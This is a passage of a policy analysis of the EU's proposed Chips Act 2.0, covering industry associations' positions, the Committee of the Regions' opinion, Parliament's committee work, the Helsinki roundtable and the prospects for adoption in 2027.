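These figures are a problem for the plans that followed the Nexperia dispute, because Europe depends most obviously on Asia for ordinary packaging, and European plants are least competitive there. An investment subsidy could help a company build such a plant, but the plant would then have to compete on price. Automation could reduce the cost gap. Otherwise, customers would have to pay more for a secure supply, or governments would have to keep subsidising plants. Advanced packaging looks much easier to sustain.

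SEMI Europe asks for faster grid connections, early checks on water supply and tax incentives coordinated between governments. DIGITALEUROPE also wants tax incentives for investment and running costs. Tax relief on running costs would address the disadvantage more directly than a one-off grant, but it is close to the permanent subsidy that Baden-Württemberg rejects.

SEMI Europe and DIGITALEUROPE both want industry to have more say over priorities and projects. SEMI Europe fears that the Commission could informally pick the new industrial alliance's steering committee before the law is adopted. Asking for a transparent procedure is reasonable. Mandatory consultation on individual projects is riskier, because the companies that know the technology best may also be the applicants or their competitors. DIGITALEUROPE suggests also involving private investors, which would provide a more independent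 view of whether a project is commercially viable.

DIGITALEUROPE argues against compulsory dual sourcing under Article 32 on practical grounds. Testing a second supplier's chip is expensive, and a buyer that splits its order may pay both suppliers a higher price. Splitting orders also hurts the suppliers, because a fab has to run close to capacity to be competitive. These costs are a reason to stockpile simple, cheap parts instead, since extra stock of the same part needs no new testing. Stocks of expensive processors would tie up far more money and might become outdated.

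SEMI Europe fears that the foundry and the grand challenges could leave little EU money for pilot lines and mature chips. It estimates that the foundry will cost EUR 20 to 30 billion, the lower half of the Commission's range. It also supports an industry advisory group's call for EUR 70 billion in EU funding for chips. This amount is more than the digital part of the proposed Competitiveness Fund and three and a half times DIGITALEUROPE's minimum, so it is best read as an opening bid.

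*Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), published on 5 November by ESIA, the European semiconductor industry's association, calls for chip budgets in both the Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe that other technologies can't draw on. ESIA also wants fewer restrictions on moving EU-funded technology between companies of the same group. European chipmakers need this flexibility because some have plants outside Europe, such as Infineon's in Malaysia. But a transfer within a group can also take technology out of Europe for good, which was one of the Dutch government's worries about Nexperia. ESIA proposes judging each case by the risk and by how much research and production the company does in Europe. The test's usefulness depends on whether it can be enforced after the EU has paid the grant.

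### The opinion of the regions

The European Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions also give opinions, which Parliament and the Council must consider but need not follow. Thomas Schmidt is drafting the Committee of the Regions' opinion on Chips Act 2.0 (EPP-CoR, *Thomas Schmidt appointed rapporteur CoR opinion Chips Act 2.0*). He sits in the parliament of Saxony, whose capital, Dresden, gained more than any other city from the 2023 Chips Act.

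He invited comments by 7 September through a questionnaire in the European Committee of the Regions' *EU Chips Act 2.0* (2026). According to EPP-CoR's provisional timetable, the committee responsible planned to vote in Galway on 6 October, and the full assembly on 2 and 3 December. The opinion could be most useful on the proposed label for chip regions. As a Saxon politician, he knows what such a region needs, but Saxony also has an interest in rules that favour established clusters over new ones.

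### Parliament's industry committee and the entry of 19 November

Parliament referred the proposal to its Committee on Industry, Research and Energy. One committee member will serve as rapporteur and write a draft report with amendments, and the other members can then propose their own. The committee has apparently not published a draft yet, so the changes members favour are known only in outline.

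An appraisal from European Parliament Research on 20 November gave members grounds for criticism. It found that the Commission's impact assessment lacks operational objectives, the concrete goals against which an authority can later measure a law's results. The auditors had criticised the 2023 Chips Act for the same weakness. Parliament could remedy it by adding targets to the law, such as how much packaging capacity Europe should have by a certain year.

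The day before, the proposal's entry on BILL, an automated website that tracks EU laws, had changed from "1st reading – Council of the EU" to "1st reading – European Parliament". The change is probably a correction. It almost certainly doesn't mean that the Council handed the proposal over to Parliament, because Parliament formally adopts its first-reading position before the Council does, and both work on their positions in parallel. The site lists no vote or document behind the change, its main heading still shows the proposal with the Council, and it carries a warning that its AI system can make mistakes.

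### Whether the CADA keeps pace

The European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, held a joint hearing on the two proposals in the autumn. *Securing Europe's Digital and Industrial Future* (EPP Group, 2026) lists members, EU officials and companies as the intended participants. A joint hearing is useful because the proposals define European chips differently, and negotiating them separately could widen the differences.

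Parliament and the Council can adopt the laws at different times, and the Irish presidency's target for the chip law does not apply to the CADA. The CADA will probably take longer because it twice failed the Commission's internal review and governments have to decide how far to exclude American cloud providers. That decision has much larger diplomatic consequences than most of the chip proposal.

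A delay of a few months would do little harm to the planned link between data centres and European chip production, since the foundry will not make its first test wafers before 2030. The greater risk is that negotiators finish the chip law first and then change the CADA's hardware rules without checking that they are still consistent with it. They will at least need to update the CADA's reference to the 2023 Chips Act.

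### Virkkunen's roundtable in Helsinki

On 4 December Virkkunen presented the Chips Act 2.0 to the chip industry at a roundtable in Helsinki. According to the European Commission's report, participants included the Finnish government, members of Parliament, the incoming Lithuanian presidency and leaders of more than 20 companies and research organisations. Jean-Luc di Paola-Galloni of the French car parts maker Valeo chaired the meeting. He also leads the industry side of the Chips Joint Undertaking.

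Virkkunen asked companies to say early which chips they will need, share their expertise and invest alongside the public sector. The first request addresses the proposal's demand problem. Forecasts help chipmakers plan, but banks lend far more readily against signed orders. The European Commission reports no purchase commitments from the meeting, and companies have little reason to make any while they don't know what the plants will produce or what the chips will cost.

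She also called for a swift agreement between Parliament and the Council. The Commission says it will use the roundtable discussion in the negotiations and in preparing to carry out the law. The roundtable followed a two-day industry conference with more than 750 participants, where the Commission could point to the recent launch of the European design platform under the 2023 Chips Act.

### The timetable for 2027

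Lithuania takes over the Council presidency on 1 January 2027, so it will have to meet Ireland's target of adoption by the end of June. The history of the 2023 Chips Act suggests that this will be difficult:

| Step | 2023 Chips Act | Chips Act 2.0 at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 8 February 2022 | 3 June 2026 |
| Council agrees its position | 1 December 2022 | Late March 2027 |
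| Parliament's industry committee votes | 24 January 2023 | Mid-May 2027 |
| Parliament and the Council reach a deal | 18 April 2023 | August 2027 |
| Final approval by the Council | 25 July 2023 | November 2027 |

To meet the target, negotiators would have to be over four months faster than last time. This is possible because the new proposal keeps the structure of a law that officials already know. But they also have to settle new rules on ownership, public purchasing and strategic projects, and will struggle to judge the most expensive projects before they know the next EU budget. EU leaders are due to discuss that budget again on 17 and 18 December.

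The Commission's crisis blueprint is also due in the second quarter of 2027, and may have to rely on the 2023 Chips Act if the new law is late. A delay until November would matter even more for the Chips for Europe Initiative 2.0, because its funding under the draft ends with the current EU budget in December 2027, about a month later.
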